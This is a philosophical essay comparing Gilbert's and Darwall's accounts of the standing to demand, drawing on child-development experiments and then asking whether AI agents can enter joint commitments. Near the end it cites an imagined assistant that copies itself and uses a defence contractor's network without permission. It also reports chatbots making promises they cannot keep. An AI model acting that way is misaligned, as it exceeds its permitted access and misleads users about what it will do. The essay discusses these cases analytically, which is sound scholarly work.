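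One could repair the equivalence by saying that Dan owes the money to whoever can demand it in their own name. Cruft includes this qualification when describing the standing that normally comes with being owed a duty. The qualification works for Darwall, who can say that Clara demands the money on her own behalf and Tom demands it as a representative of the moral community. It helps Gilbert less, because she explains standing by co-authorship. If Tom and Dan are parties to a rule about debts, Tom has standing as a co-author of that rule, just as Clara has standing as a co-author of her agreement with Dan. It is then unclear why only Clara would be speaking in her own name.

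Gilbert has a better answer. Suppose Dan had promised Tom to repay Clara. He would then owe it to Tom to pay her, but he wouldn't owe Tom a hundred dollars. Similarly, if Tom and Dan are parties to a rule about debts, Dan can owe it to Tom to follow the rule while owing the money only to Clara. This makes Sreenivasan's conclusion about the German strangers less absurd, as long as his mother had joined them in accepting a rule about bringing up children. If she hadn't, Gilbert has to say they had no standing to correct her.

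### An infant or an animal that cannot make demands

An infant can't express readiness for a joint commitment, so on Gilbert's account nobody can owe an infant anything in her sense of "owe". Its parents may be jointly committed to feeding it, but then each owes this to the other, and the infant is only the beneficiary, as the poor are of the duty of charity. Gilbert can still say that it would be very wrong to let the infant starve, and she doesn't deny that it may have moral rights of some other kind.

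*Addressing the Addressive Theory of Rights* (Bowen 2021) describes two theories of what makes a duty directed, or owed to someone. On the Demand Theory, people owe a duty to someone if and only if, and because, that person has the standing to demand that they perform it. On the Will Theory, they owe it to someone if and only if, and because, that person has the power to waive it. Babies can neither demand that people perform duties nor waive them, so replacing the standing to demand with the power to waive doesn't explain how people can owe duties to babies.

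Two of Darwall's remarks suggest different answers to whether people can have obligations to a creature that can't make claims. He says that people can have rights without claiming them, which explains why you can wrong someone who is asleep. But he also discusses debts of gratitude, where it sounds strained to say that a benefactor has a right to be thanked. He says the benefactor must at least have some similar standing, such as the standing to take ingratitude personally, if the obligation is really *to* her. By that standard, people can't have obligations to a creature that lacks any such standing.

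Darwall could say that infants have authority but need others to exercise it for them. When a baby inherits a throne, a regent rules in the baby's name until the child is old enough. A guardian might likewise make demands in an infant's name, and an adult can later resent how people treated her when she was too young to object. This reply makes less sense for animals. Someone who demands that Stern take his sick dog to the vet is protecting the dog's interests, but isn't exercising authority that the dog will later exercise for itself.

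Anyone who is sure that torturing a dog wrongs the dog should therefore doubt that being wronged always involves having authority. This is a bigger problem for Darwall than for Gilbert, because he offers a theory of what it is to wrong someone, while she tries to explain only demand-rights. Her theory can be true even if people have duties to animals in another sense.

### A rebuker who has defaulted in the same way

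Suppose José abandoned Marta halfway to the bank last week and never apologised. This week Marta abandons José, and he rebukes her for it. She might well answer, "You're one to talk!"

G. A. Cohen (2006) discussed replies of this kind in *Casting the First Stone*, which asks who is in a position to condemn terrorists. Cohen pointed out that people can deflect a condemnation without denying that it is true, by saying that the speaker has done something similar or helped bring about what he or she is condemning. The lookout who tells his partner to put the silver back is open to the second reply, at least while he is still keeping watch.

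Several philosophers have tried to explain why hypocrites lose the standing to blame. R. Jay Wallace's *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010) argues that hypocrites treat their own interest in avoiding blame as more important than other people's. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller's *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018) describes a hypocrite as someone disposed to blame others, but not himself, for violating a norm, without any good reason for the difference. In their view, he implicitly rejects the equality of persons, which gives people the right to blame one another, and so forfeits that right for violations of that norm.

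In *Why the Moral Equality Account of the Hypocrite's Lack of Standing to Blame Fails*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) objects to the view that hypocrites lose their standing to blame because they treat people unequally. A woman who harshly blames herself for faults she readily overlooks in others also treats people unequally, yet she doesn't seem to lose her standing. This suggests that hypocrites lose theirs specifically because they favour themselves.

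Darwall discusses hypocrisy in a footnote responding to an objection from Julia Markovits. He says that even if wrongdoers lose their representative authority, blame still presupposes an authority that everyone has unless they have violated the demand themselves. But he thinks wrongdoers need this authority to blame themselves, so they must be able to keep it for that purpose while losing the authority to blame others. Fritz and Miller's account suggests that hypocrites lose the authority to blame others, but a thief who blames himself as readily as he blames other thieves isn't a hypocrite.

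On Gilbert's account, José cannot lose his standing by being a hypocrite. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert (2009) imagines that Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill, and that each privately decides on the way up to go only halfway. When they meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, Olive says to the top, and Gilbert thinks this is true. Neither of them can get out of the plan just by deciding not to carry it out. So if Ned stops halfway, Olive has the standing to rebuke him, even though she had decided to do the same.

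A party who has broken a commitment is still one of the parties who made it, so the breach doesn't by itself remove their standing either. But it may free the other party. If Rita doesn't walk Fido, Peter may no longer have to groom Tibbles. If so, Rita can't rebuke him for not doing it, but the reason is that he no longer owes it to her, not that she is a hypocrite. Last week's walk and this week's were separate commitments. Gilbert therefore has to say that José has the standing to rebuke Marta but isn't justified in using it.

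That seems too weak, because Marta is refusing to answer to José, at least until he admits what he did last week, and not merely criticising his manners. Hypocrisy also seems to affect rebukes more than demands. José can surely still tell Marta to keep walking, just as a man who never pays his own debts can collect what other people owe him. But Gilbert treats the standing to demand and the standing to rebuke as one relation, except perhaps in institutions. Gilbert could answer that José has both, and that his demand is easier to justify because it might still get them to the bank, while by rebuking Marta he is mainly passing judgement on her. This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't explain why Marta seems entitled to ignore the rebuke.

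### A wronged party who releases or forgives

Gilbert describes Queenie and Rom, who are walking to a nearby town to shop. On both accounts, Queenie may stop if she asks to and Rom agrees. The accounts differ if Rom tells her, without being asked, that she doesn't have to come. On Darwall's account, he can release her from what she owes him at his own discretion, while on Gilbert's, their commitment doesn't end unless she agrees. Gilbert's verdict is plausible here, since Queenie might protest that they had a plan. Requiring both parties to agree is much less plausible for promises, since the recipient seems able to release the promiser without the promiser's agreement.

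For Gilbert, someone who decides not to enforce a right still has it. If forgiving Queenie just meant deciding not to rebuke her, Rom could forgive her on Monday and rebuke her on Tuesday without going back on anything. Darwall says a victim who forgives moves past holding the offender personally responsible. His account better explains why Tuesday's rebuke would be out of place, though it leaves open whether Rom has lost the authority to rebuke her or has only committed himself not to use it.

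The accounts also disagree about forgiveness. Suppose Belle tells Alice that she forgives her for not killing Cass. On Gilbert's account, Alice failed to do something she owed Belle, so there is something for Belle to forgive. On Darwall's, Alice did Belle no wrong, so Belle's forgiveness is as misplaced as her resentment would be. Darwall's verdict is surely more natural.

### What intuitions about the cases can settle

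The table gives the verdict that each account most plausibly supports.

| Case | Gilbert | Darwall |
|---|---|---|
| Partners in a wrongful plan | Each has standing to demand that the other do their part, but should not use it. | Neither has moral standing to demand this, and anyone can demand that they stop. |
| Landowner and stranger | The owner has standing only if both are parties to a suitable joint commitment. | The owner has standing if the stranger morally owes it to her to keep off. |
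| Third party and debtor | The third party has standing only as a party to a joint commitment, such as a shared rule about debts. | The third party can blame the debtor, perhaps without having standing to say so, but cannot release or forgive him. |
| Infant or animal | Neither can have a demand-right. | An infant may have authority that others exercise for it, but an animal probably has none. |
| Rebuker who has defaulted | The rebuker keeps the standing while the other person still owes the act, but may not be justified in using it. | The rebuker may lose the authority to blame others, but not the authority to blame himself. |
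| Release and forgiveness | Release requires all the parties, while one party alone can decide not to rebuke. | The wronged party can release or forgive alone, but other people can still blame someone she has forgiven. |

One clear example of standing without joint commitment would refute Gilbert's conjecture, and the train passenger seems to be one. The feeling that she would be right to say "Get off my foot!" might show only that she would be justified in saying it. But the man also seems to owe her an answer, and she seems able to excuse him in a way that a bystander can't, which is good evidence that she has standing.

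Intuitions are less helpful when both accounts predict them. *Intuitions about joint commitment* sets out Gilbert's argument from the story of Ned and Olive. What Olive tells Pam seems correct, which supports the view that Ned couldn't cancel their intention alone. This in turn supports the view that acting together essentially involves joint commitment. But someone could agree with Olive and think she is only reporting what she and Ned had agreed to do.

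How much an intuition proves also depends on the question. Gilbert wants to know what people mean when they talk about acting together, and their judgements are direct evidence of this, even if the idea turns out to be confused. But although everyone understands Carol's rebuke, Jack may have no reason to keep quiet. Similarly, people may resent wrongdoers without having the authority that Darwall thinks resentment presupposes.

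Intuitions also differ from place to place, as Sreenivasan illustrates with his mother's experience in the park. He concludes that a theory of rights shouldn't depend on who is right about whose business something is. Gilbert and Darwall can both allow for some local variation. For Gilbert, societies may jointly accept different rules. Darwall can hold that people who have the authority to blame someone don't always have the standing to say so.

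## Experiments on how children and adults treat a partner who defaults

Philosophers' intuitions about Marta and José may not be typical, and even if they are, they don't show when people acquire such intuitions or what prompts them. Experiments can help with this. Many of the relevant ones study young children, and the psychologist Michael Tomasello took part in a large share of them. In *The moral psychology of obligation*, Tomasello (2020) uses them to defend a theory of where the sense of obligation comes from that borrows from both Gilbert and Darwall.

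Tomasello's theory is meant to explain two things about this feeling of obligation. People feel that they have to do something even though they don't want to, and the feeling is accompanied by exchanges in which the injured party protests and the offender apologises, makes an excuse or feels guilty. Tomasello proposes that people who depend on one another to reach a goal come to think of themselves as a "we" that regulates what each of them does. On this theory, if José feels obliged to keep walking, he feels pressure from what he and Marta expect of him as a pair.

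### How the sense of obligation might begin in collaboration

Tomasello thinks early humans eventually could no longer feed themselves without working together, so anyone nobody wanted as a partner was likely to die. People chose the best partners they could get, but they also tried to improve the ones they had by protesting bad behavior. A protest gives offenders a chance to do better of their own accord before the others drop them. Chimpanzees in some groups hunt monkeys together, but according to Tomasello they don't rebuke one another for hunting badly or make excuses for their own bad hunting.

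Children develop a sense of obligation in two steps. At around three, they begin to feel obligated to the particular partner they are playing or working with. Between three and five, they start to identify with a cultural group and to treat its norms as binding on everyone in it. Tomasello matches these steps to Darwall's distinction between directed and undirected obligation.

So children understand directed obligations first, whereas Darwall thinks individual authority depends on representative authority. Both claims could be true, just as a child can buy sweets years before she understands the currency that her purchase depends on.

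Tomasello's evidence includes a sharing experiment by Hamann and colleagues, in which pairs of three-year-olds pulled in rewards together and one child got more by luck. About three-quarters of the time, the lucky child handed over enough to make the shares equal. Children who hadn't worked together almost never did this. Tomasello argues that mere fondness for a partner can't explain the result, because the children gave only enough to even things up. But an unlucky child who says "I only have one" may be complaining, hinting or just reporting a fact, so studies of protest are better evidence about standing.

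### Partners who leave a joint game

In *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments*, Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues (2009) had an adult agree with a child to play a game together and then stop playing. The 24 three-year-olds waited for her or tried to get her to rejoin significantly more often than when she had joined in uninvited. The 24 two-year-olds didn't make this distinction.

In a second experiment, a more attractive game lured the child away from the adult. Most three-year-olds who had agreed to play with the adult acknowledged that they were leaving. Tomasello describes some asking permission ("I'll go over there now, OK?"), some apologising, some just announcing that they were going, and some hesitating and looking anxiously at the adult. Children who had not agreed to play with the adult were less likely to do any of this.

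A child who asks permission treats the adult as someone who could refuse, as we would expect on Gilbert's account. A child who only announces that she is going may think, as Roth suggests, that she can withdraw on her own but owes her partner a warning. Because both count as acknowledging the commitment, the result doesn't show that three-year-olds think they need their partner's agreement to leave.

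Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019), in *Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment*, came closer to testing this. They had 144 children agree to play a game with a puppet. The puppet then left after asking permission and getting it, after only giving notice, or without doing either. According to Tomasello, children whose puppet had asked or given notice let it go without protest and waited longer for it to come back.

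Notice seems to have satisfied the children, which is a little awkward for Gilbert because giving notice doesn't normally end a joint commitment. Perhaps a child who hears the announcement and doesn't object has tacitly agreed. To rule that out, the puppet would have to announce that it was leaving, hear the child say no, and leave anyway.

Joint commitments also affect what children do during a game. In *Three-year-olds' understanding of the consequences of joint commitments*, Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013) had some three-year-olds agree to assemble a puzzle with a puppet, while others assembled their own puzzle as the puppet assembled another. Those who had made the agreement were more likely to wait for the puppet, help it without being asked, and take over its role when necessary. In another study, by Kachel and Tomasello, three-year-olds who had made a joint commitment resisted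 a bribe to desert their partner more often than those who were just playing side by side.

Kanngiesser (2017) points out that the two studies by Gräfenhain and colleagues don't separate the effect of agreement from that of collaboration. Children in the collaborative condition had both agreed to do something and done it with a partner, while those in the comparison condition acted individually and made no agreement. An experiment by Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello, summarised by Kachel and colleagues, better isolates the effect of agreement. Three- and five-year-olds kept at a boring cleaning task for longer if they had agreed with an adult to do it. This result fits Gilbert's account, but it fits equally well with the view that morality requires people to keep their promises.

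### Partners who fail on purpose and partners who can't help it

Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2018), in *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role*, looked at whether it matters to children why a partner lets them down. They had 72 pairs of three-year-olds make a joint commitment to play a game in which they tried to win a marble and "feed" it to an elephant (BOLD, *Even three-year-olds have a keen sense of fairness*). Only one child in each pair was a subject, so the results cover 72 children across three conditions. Depending on the condition, the game stopped partway through because the partner deliberately defected, because she didn't know how to play, or because the apparatus broke.

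When a partner defected deliberately, the children protested, got upset and later told on the partner. They tended to teach partners who didn't know how to play, and they blamed the apparatus when it broke. In a press release from the Society for Research in Child Development, Svetlova noted that the outcome was the same in all three conditions, so disappointment about the game can't explain the children's different reactions.

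Darwall's account ties blame to the lack of an excuse, so it naturally explains why three-year-olds teach an ignorant partner instead of rebuking her. Gilbert could reply that the partner still failed to do what she owed, and that rebuking her would merely have been unkind. But a child who starts teaching her partner doesn't seem to be holding back a rebuke out of politeness.

The children's words are harder to interpret. Tomasello reports that they said things like "One must pull on the rope" and "That's not how it is done", instead of saying that they disliked what their partner was doing. He concludes that they were appealing to a standard for anyone in that role. But the partner need not owe it to the other child to meet that standard. From around the age of three, children also protest when they see other people breaking rules, so the deserted children may have been enforcing the rules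 of the game, as any onlooker might, and not claiming a partner's special standing. Experimenters could test this by having a third child watch the defection and seeing whether the onlooker protests as much as the deserted child.

Other experiments that Tomasello describes test whether children hold people to norms those people haven't accepted. Schmidt and colleagues found that children protested when someone who had agreed to a norm broke it, but not when someone who hadn't agreed did the same thing. This is the best evidence here for a joint-commitment reading, because only the agreement differs. However, in studies by Göckeritz, Hardecker and their colleagues, five-year-olds who had invented rules for a new game told newcomers, "You have to play it this way." The newcomers hadn't helped make the rules, although they may have seemed to accept them by sitting down to play.

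In another study by Schmidt and colleagues, children enforced conventional norms only on members of their own group, but they protested when anyone, including an outsider, harmed a group member. This favours a more general moral reading of the protests, since the outsiders had committed themselves to nothing.

The victim in this study belonged to the children's own group, so the result doesn't show that children regard everyone as equally accountable to everyone else. Marjorie Rhodes told three- and four-year-olds about two made-up groups, the flurps and the zazes. The children expected members of a group not to harm one another, and thought it less bad for them to harm outsiders. Tomasello takes this as evidence that young children think obligations hold only within a "we".

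### Whether the assurance or the collaboration matters

In a commentary published with Tomasello's article, Bratman asks which part of collaborating produces the sense of obligation. A child playing ball with an adult can give him the ball because she sees that they will go on playing only if she does, without thinking that she owes it to him. Tomasello says that children playing spontaneously with an adult don't take leave as they do after an agreement. Yet they are surely playing *together*. Bratman concludes that the sense of obligation comes from the assurances partners give each other, which people can also give without collaborating, for example insincerely.

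Bratman is right that collaboration alone doesn't explain the results. But we can't tell from the results whether children respond to each other's assurances or to a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. When an adult says "Why don't you guys do this together, OK?" and both children say "OK", they openly express their readiness and also assure each other that they will take part.

Studying children who don't depend on their partner could separate the two. If Gilbert is right that the parties' rights don't depend on reliance, a child should still protest if her partner deserts her in a game she can easily finish alone. Warneken and colleagues found that young children try to bring back a partner who has stopped even when they know they could get the same result alone. But inviting someone back isn't rebuking them for leaving, and the child may just enjoy the company.

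Philip Pettit poses a dilemma for Tomasello. If collaborating just means having intentions that fit together, as Bratman holds, Tomasello has to explain how obligation suddenly arises. If it means having a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, he has assumed obligation from the start. Tomasello replies that obligation develops by degrees. In an experiment by Siposova and colleagues, a child and an adult were collecting small rewards when they got the chance to obtain a large one together. The adult looked excitedly at the child and then at the large reward but didn't propose anything. The children went for the large reward and quite often scolded the adult for slacking. Kachel and Tomasello found that implicit commitments like this produce a weaker sense of obligation than explicit ones.

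A feeling of obligation can grow by degrees, but it is less clear that standing can. Tomasello gives the example of an acquaintance who has promised to come to a party with thirty guests but doesn't feel very obligated to go. On Gilbert's account, the host has the standing to demand that he come, even if it hardly matters whether he does. The children's weaker sense of obligation after a mere look may likewise show only that they were less sure they had a commitment. If so, the feeling would vary with their confidence or with how much was at stake, while their partner would either have standing or lack it.

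None of these experiments tests Gilbert's view of partners in a wrongful plan, because the children were playing harmless games. A more revealing experiment would have two children agree to play a mean trick on someone and then have one of them back out. The other might naturally object, "You said you would!" If children objected this way even while admitting that the trick was wrong, that would suggest that they treat such agreements as binding.

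### Adults and different cultures

Gilbert describes her own evidence about adults as "informal observation including self-observation". *Joint Action Lecture 04* quotes this remark and shows how limited such evidence can be. The lecturer thinks Gilbert had a great insight when she noticed that Sue is in a special position to criticise Jack if he walks too fast for her on their walk. But the lecturer finds it ridiculous to suppose that walking together always gives each person a right to the other's continued company. Roth points out that someone might set out in a noncommittal spirit because they suspect the other person will be irritable.

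David Dunning, Detlef Fetchenhauer and Thomas Schlösser, also commenting on Tomasello, argue that adults feel obligations even to strangers. In their experiments, a participant could keep $5 or give it to a stranger they would never meet. If they gave it away, it became $20, and the stranger could keep it all or return $10. On average, participants put the chance of getting anything back at only 40 to 50 percent, but clear majorities still handed over the money. On average, they said that trusting the stranger was more something they should do than something they wanted to do. About 80 percent of the strangers returned the $10.

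These participants had no joint commitment with the stranger. Dunning and his co-authors think the participants felt they had to respect the stranger's character, which sounds like Darwall's account. But people can feel they should do something for someone without thinking that person can demand it. A stranger who received nothing would hardly have standing to rebuke the participant for keeping the $5. Participants who hand over the money and get nothing back are more relevant. If they resent the stranger and think they are owed an explanation, they believe they have standing without any agreement.

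Culture also affects who owes what. Andrea Bender describes a study of conditional promises in Germany, China and Tonga. In Tonga, someone who said "If you do this for me, I'll do that for you" put the other person under pressure to do the favour, and was less obliged to keep their own side. Bender suggests that Tongans, whose society greatly values mutual help, hear such a promise as a request. On Gilbert's account, proposing an exchange can't by itself oblige the addressee to do the favour. But Tongans might be jointly committed to helping one another, in which case the speaker is only saying what help they want.

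People also differ in how willing they are to hold defaulters to account. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran economic games in many societies and found that participants varied widely in the shares they would accept from an anonymous member of their group and in how much they would pay to punish someone who broke a norm of cooperation. Tomasello thinks such differences emerge mainly in middle childhood, after children have learned what their culture expects. But he concedes that his theory can't be considered established for all humans while the only detailed evidence on child development comes from rich Western societies.

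### A testable psychology based on Darwall

Isern-Mas and Gomila (2020), in *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint*, try to turn Darwall's account into a description of how real people hold one another to demands. They doubt that anyone can occupy the shared standpoint from which Darwall thinks people can judge whether a demand is legitimate. They start instead from particular people who read each other's intentions and emotions, make demands by showing resentment or hurt, and accept or reject others' demands.

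Isern-Mas and Gomila think people feel bound by one another's demands because they belong to a very social species whose members need lasting bonds. If so, people should care more about a demand from a friend, or anyone else they are attached to, than about one from a stranger. Isern-Mas and Gomila also expect people to show reactive attitudes that Darwall would consider unwarranted. Suppose you have promised to have dinner with your friend Patrick, but on the way you stop to help someone in a car accident because nobody else can. You aren't to blame for missing dinner, but Patrick may still be hurt, and he would be puzzled if you felt no guilt.

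Isern-Mas and Gomila report no experiments, but psychologists could test these predictions by varying how close two people are and how good an excuse one of them has. The elephant game experiment already varied the excuse. The children were less upset when their partner couldn't help failing, which fits Darwall's account, but they could still have felt the kind of hurt Patrick feels.

Their approach also suggests testing animals for second-personal competence by checking whether they address claims to one another through emotional reactions. But resentment is hard to tell from frustration. Frans de Waal and others think that some primates get angry when another animal violates a norm, while Tomasello's group thinks the animals are only disappointed. Sarah Brosnan and de Waal reported in 2003 that capuchin monkeys have a sense of fairness, but Tomasello counts six published failures to replicate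 the result, from five other laboratories. Varying why the partner fails to help would be useful here too, because an animal that is merely frustrated should react in much the same way whether its partner is unwilling or unable.

Making Darwall's account testable in this way creates a difficulty. Isern-Mas and Gomila think that the legitimacy of moral norms comes from the demands people actually make and accept, which settle over time into a shared code. They compare this code to a grammar, which depends on its speakers but which no speaker can change alone. They mention a torturer who doesn't recognise his victim's demands. Darwall can say that the victim has the authority to make them anyway. But if legitimacy depends on what a community has come to accept, it is hard to see what authority the victim has in a community that sides with torturers.

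### Believing that one has standing and having it

Even if further experiments showed that people everywhere protest when partners break agreements, and that they all think they are entitled to, they could still be wrong about having this authority. The five-year-olds who told newcomers how to play their game seem to have been as convinced of their standing as the children whose partners deserted them, but it is much less clear that the newcomers owed them anything.

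Tomasello's evolutionary theory makes it harder to infer that people have standing from their conviction that they do. If early humans who took protests seriously found better partners, their descendants would tend to believe in standing whether or not anyone had it. This doesn't show that nobody has standing, since evolution presumably also helps explain why people can count, and they usually count correctly. But we can check a count of apples against the apples, and we have no similarly independent way to check whether Marta has authority over José.

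Darwall objects to Tomasello that a sense of obligation is psychological but the obligation itself is not, just as mathematical intuition is psychological but mathematics is not. Tomasello replies that people who feel obliged are sensing what they should do to fit the understanding they share with their partners, and he asks what is not psychological about that. But even if that understanding is psychological, whether people ought to live up to it may not be a psychological question. Tomasello partly accepts this, granting that no explanation of obligation can tell us what we ought to do.

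If either philosopher is right, experiments can still establish some of the facts on which standing depends. They can show whether two three-year-olds understand enough to make a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, or whether a child has the second-personal competence that Darwall considers sufficient for being subject to moral obligation. But they cannot show that co-authoring a joint commitment or having this competence confers authority.

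## Arguments over whether an AI system can enter a joint commitment

The question of whether someone understands enough to make a joint commitment also arises for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. People now make what sound like agreements with these agents. Suppose Hanna asks one to finish a report with her by Friday. She will write the introduction and check the figures, and the agent will draft the other chapters. The agent replies, "Yes, let's. You'll have my chapters on Thursday." If Hanna had made this arrangement with a colleague, Gilbert would say that they were jointly committed and that each could demand that the other do their part.

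Gilbert says that joint commitments have their source in "human wills". But she is explaining how people bind one another and does not argue that only people can, so we can apply her conditions to an AI system one at a time.

### Readiness that is expressed and not merely worded

An AI system's fluency counts for little in deciding whether it can enter a joint commitment. Its reply must express readiness to be jointly committed, and words are neither sufficient nor necessary for that. Two actors who say "Shall we dance?" and "Yes! Let's" on stage haven't committed themselves to anything, because the words don't express anyone's readiness. Gilbert (2007), in *Mutual Recognition, Common Knowledge, and Joint Attention*, describes staring at a stranger across a library table until he looked up. They nodded, smiled and went back to what they were doing. Gilbert thinks this was enough to commit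 them jointly to recognising that they were both there.

One reason for doubt is that AI systems agree to things they can't do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied replies such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from chatbots that won't run again until the user writes. Five models were given 293 requests that called for later action. When the models had no tools and no information about their set-up, 37.2 percent of the replies from four small models contained a promise that the model had no way to keep. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, the figure was 4.4 percent.

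Being unable to perform doesn't alone show that a party isn't ready to be jointly committed. A man who promises to catch a train that no longer runs has still made a promise. Gilbert treats incapacity as a special way of leaving a joint activity, in which the person says they have to stop without asking the others to agree. She also thinks Marta and José can be jointly committed to reaching the bank while each secretly plans to give up, so being ready to be committed can't require intending to perform.

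Empty promises are suspicious for a different reason. If a system says "I'll remind you" just as readily when it has no way to do so, its words don't seem to depend on what it is agreeing to. GPT-6.1 Sol did better. Without tools, it mostly declined or told users how to get the result themselves. When it had a scheduler, it used it in 34.8 percent of its replies, and in most of another 36.5 percent it asked for details first. This behaviour presumably comes from training, but people also have to learn when to say "Yes, let's".

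*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recommends abstracting from the human features of speech acts until we find a notion that fits machine-learning systems. We could surely find some notion of commitment that fits them, but it would help explain the standing to demand and rebuke only if a system that commits itself in this sense owes somebody something.

### What Hanna and the agent can know about each other

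For common knowledge, Gilbert requires the parties to have enough evidence to be sure of each step in an endless series of beliefs about each other, and "a sense" that the matter is out in the open. They don't have to work through the series.

A written conversation is unusually good evidence of what each party said. It is harder to know whether the agent has a sense of anything. If having a sense of something just means being able to draw the right conclusions about it when they matter, a capable agent can do that. For example, it can work out that Hanna will expect the chapters on Thursday because it told her she would have them.

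Hanna has the harder task, because the transcript shows what the agent said, not whether it was ready to be bound. If she knows that chatbots make empty promises, she may not have enough evidence to be justifiably certain that it was ready. In that case, she and the agent wouldn't be jointly committed even if it was.

Agents can also cooperate without anything like common knowledge. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents needed an intermediate result from a partner, though nobody had told them that a partner existed. Even Miller's John and Mary, in their locked rooms with the chocolate machine, knew about each other. The agents succeeded together only when one left its result in a memory store and the other read it there. Agents running on gemini-3.7-flash never left a result in 100 trials. Their partners didn't get the result they needed, but no agent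 had broken a joint commitment, because none had expressed readiness to commit to the other.

### An "ought" that outweighs inclination

The constraint imposed by a joint commitment doesn't depend on temptation. José is bound to keep walking even if there is nothing he would rather do. So even if an AI agent has no inclinations for the "ought" of a joint commitment to outweigh, that wouldn't by itself keep the agent from being bound.

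Carassa, Colombetti and Morganti (2008) explain in *The Role of Joint Commitment in Intersubjectivity* that the constraint matters when motivation changes. If Ann and Bob have jointly committed to caring for each other, each has a reason to help even when they don't feel like it. Hanna's agent might come across material halfway through the report that draws it towards another task. It meets this condition only if its agreement with her still gives it a reason to continue with the report.

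Carassa and colleagues suggest that a party to a joint commitment must also be able to think that breaking it would violate something owed to a particular person. An agent that keeps agreements only because its training penalised breaking them may resemble someone who obeys an armed robber.

A system that understands what it means to owe someone something should take into account who is calling off an agreement. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that larger models, and models that reason before answering, would drop a promise if anyone directly told them to, though giving them a rule about who could release them helped. Without the rule, they seem to treat a promise as an instruction that anybody can change. Their improvement with the rule is some evidence that they can understand the difference, since children have to learn it too.

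Engineers can make a robot show much of the outward behaviour of a committed partner. In *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019) used philosophical accounts of commitment to work out what a guide robot needs in order to act jointly with people, including the ability to monitor its partner and signal proactively. A robot that checked whether a visitor was still following and gave warning before it stopped would behave as a good partner should, but it could do both without any idea that it owed the visitor anything.

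### Functional agency and a place in human practice

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. List thinks firms and states meet them too, though their "hardware" is social. If we can predict what something does by treating it as an agent, that is good evidence that it meets the conditions, but List denies that this predictability is what makes it an agent.

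Hanna's agent plausibly passes the test. It keeps track of which chapters it has finished, works towards finishing the rest, and changes its plan when a source is missing. There is therefore something that could be ready to commit. But dogs also pass, so passing can't be enough for joint commitment. List requires more of anything we hold responsible, including the capacity to judge what is right or wrong and to act on that judgement. The burglars' case suggests that parties to a joint commitment need something weaker, the ability to judge what they ought to do given what they have agreed, even if they ignore morality.

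Firms are the best precedent for a nonhuman party to a joint commitment. A critic could object that a firm responds to reasons only because its members do, while an AI system has no members. List answers that different mechanisms can produce the same responsiveness. This seems right, but it shows only that some AI system could be a party, not that Hanna's is.

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that evidence about an AI system's abilities can't settle whether it can enter a joint commitment. On this view, only people enforce standards of correctness and are accountable in conversations with language models, and a model's output has whatever standing people give it. To undertake a commitment is to occupy a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements. A model doesn't gain that position just by behaving as if it had it,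 however capable it becomes.

Fenoglio is right that the ability to talk about owing doesn't make something answerable. But Gilbert thinks two parties can bind themselves without relying on any wider practice. Fenoglio could reply that human beings already occupy the necessary position and that Gilbert takes this for granted. That reply is close to Darwall's complaint that joint commitment presupposes authority, so anyone who sides with Gilbert against Darwall has reason to reject Fenoglio's argument too.

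The claim that only people can assess anything in these conversations is also doubtful. If the agent tells Hanna that her figures don't add up, it seems to be assessing her work. Fenoglio would say that the correction has no standing until somebody accepts it, but we would still say that a junior colleague had assessed something even if everyone ignored him. The point about sanctions is stronger, since Hanna can lose her reputation and it isn't obvious what the agent can lose. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could change this.

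### Which entity would be the party

If Hanna has entered a joint commitment, it isn't obvious what the other party is. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates for the mind associated with a language model, if there is one, and the same candidates could be parties to an agreement.

The model is a mathematical function that takes part in many conversations at once. If it owed Hanna the chapters, it would still owe them to her while helping a rival with a competing report, in a conversation where it had no access to the agreement. The hardware is no better a candidate for the party that owes her the chapters. A company may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, on machines that also handle other people's conversations, so the machine that produced "Yes, let's" may do no work on the chapters.

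A third candidate is what Beckmann and Butlin call the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even here nothing persists, because only the transcript and the unchanging model connect one step of a conversation with the next. If he is right, whatever agreed on Monday will no longer exist on Thursday, so it cannot owe Hanna anything. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also draws on its internal processing of earlier text. By their count, when Llama 3 70B predicts what follows the 101st token (a word or part of a word), it draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions.

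A service may switch models in the middle of a conversation, which replaces one virtual instance with another. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a "quasi-agent" tied to the thread of a conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin explain that such a thread can pass from one model to the next.

Hanna doesn't need to know any of this to make an agreement. Gilbert didn't know who the man in the library was, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) argues that users recognise an AI character without picking out any technical unit. But a familiar manner doesn't guarantee that the same party is present. In the experiments in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), agents sometimes resumed apparently appropriate interaction while identifying themselves as the underlying model or the software around it rather than their assigned persona.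 If the persona was the party to the agreement, work on Hanna's report could continue smoothly without that party.

The thread seems the best candidate, because both the agreement and the work on the report belong to it. Agents that copy themselves complicate this. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models to speed up an internet connection. Months later, it emerges that something in the group used a defence contractor's network without permission, and nobody can say how many AI actors were involved. If Hanna's agent divided its chapters among seventeen copies, it would be natural to compare them to a firm's employees. They would do the work, but the thread that made the agreement would still owe her the chapters.

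### When the conversation ends or the model is replaced

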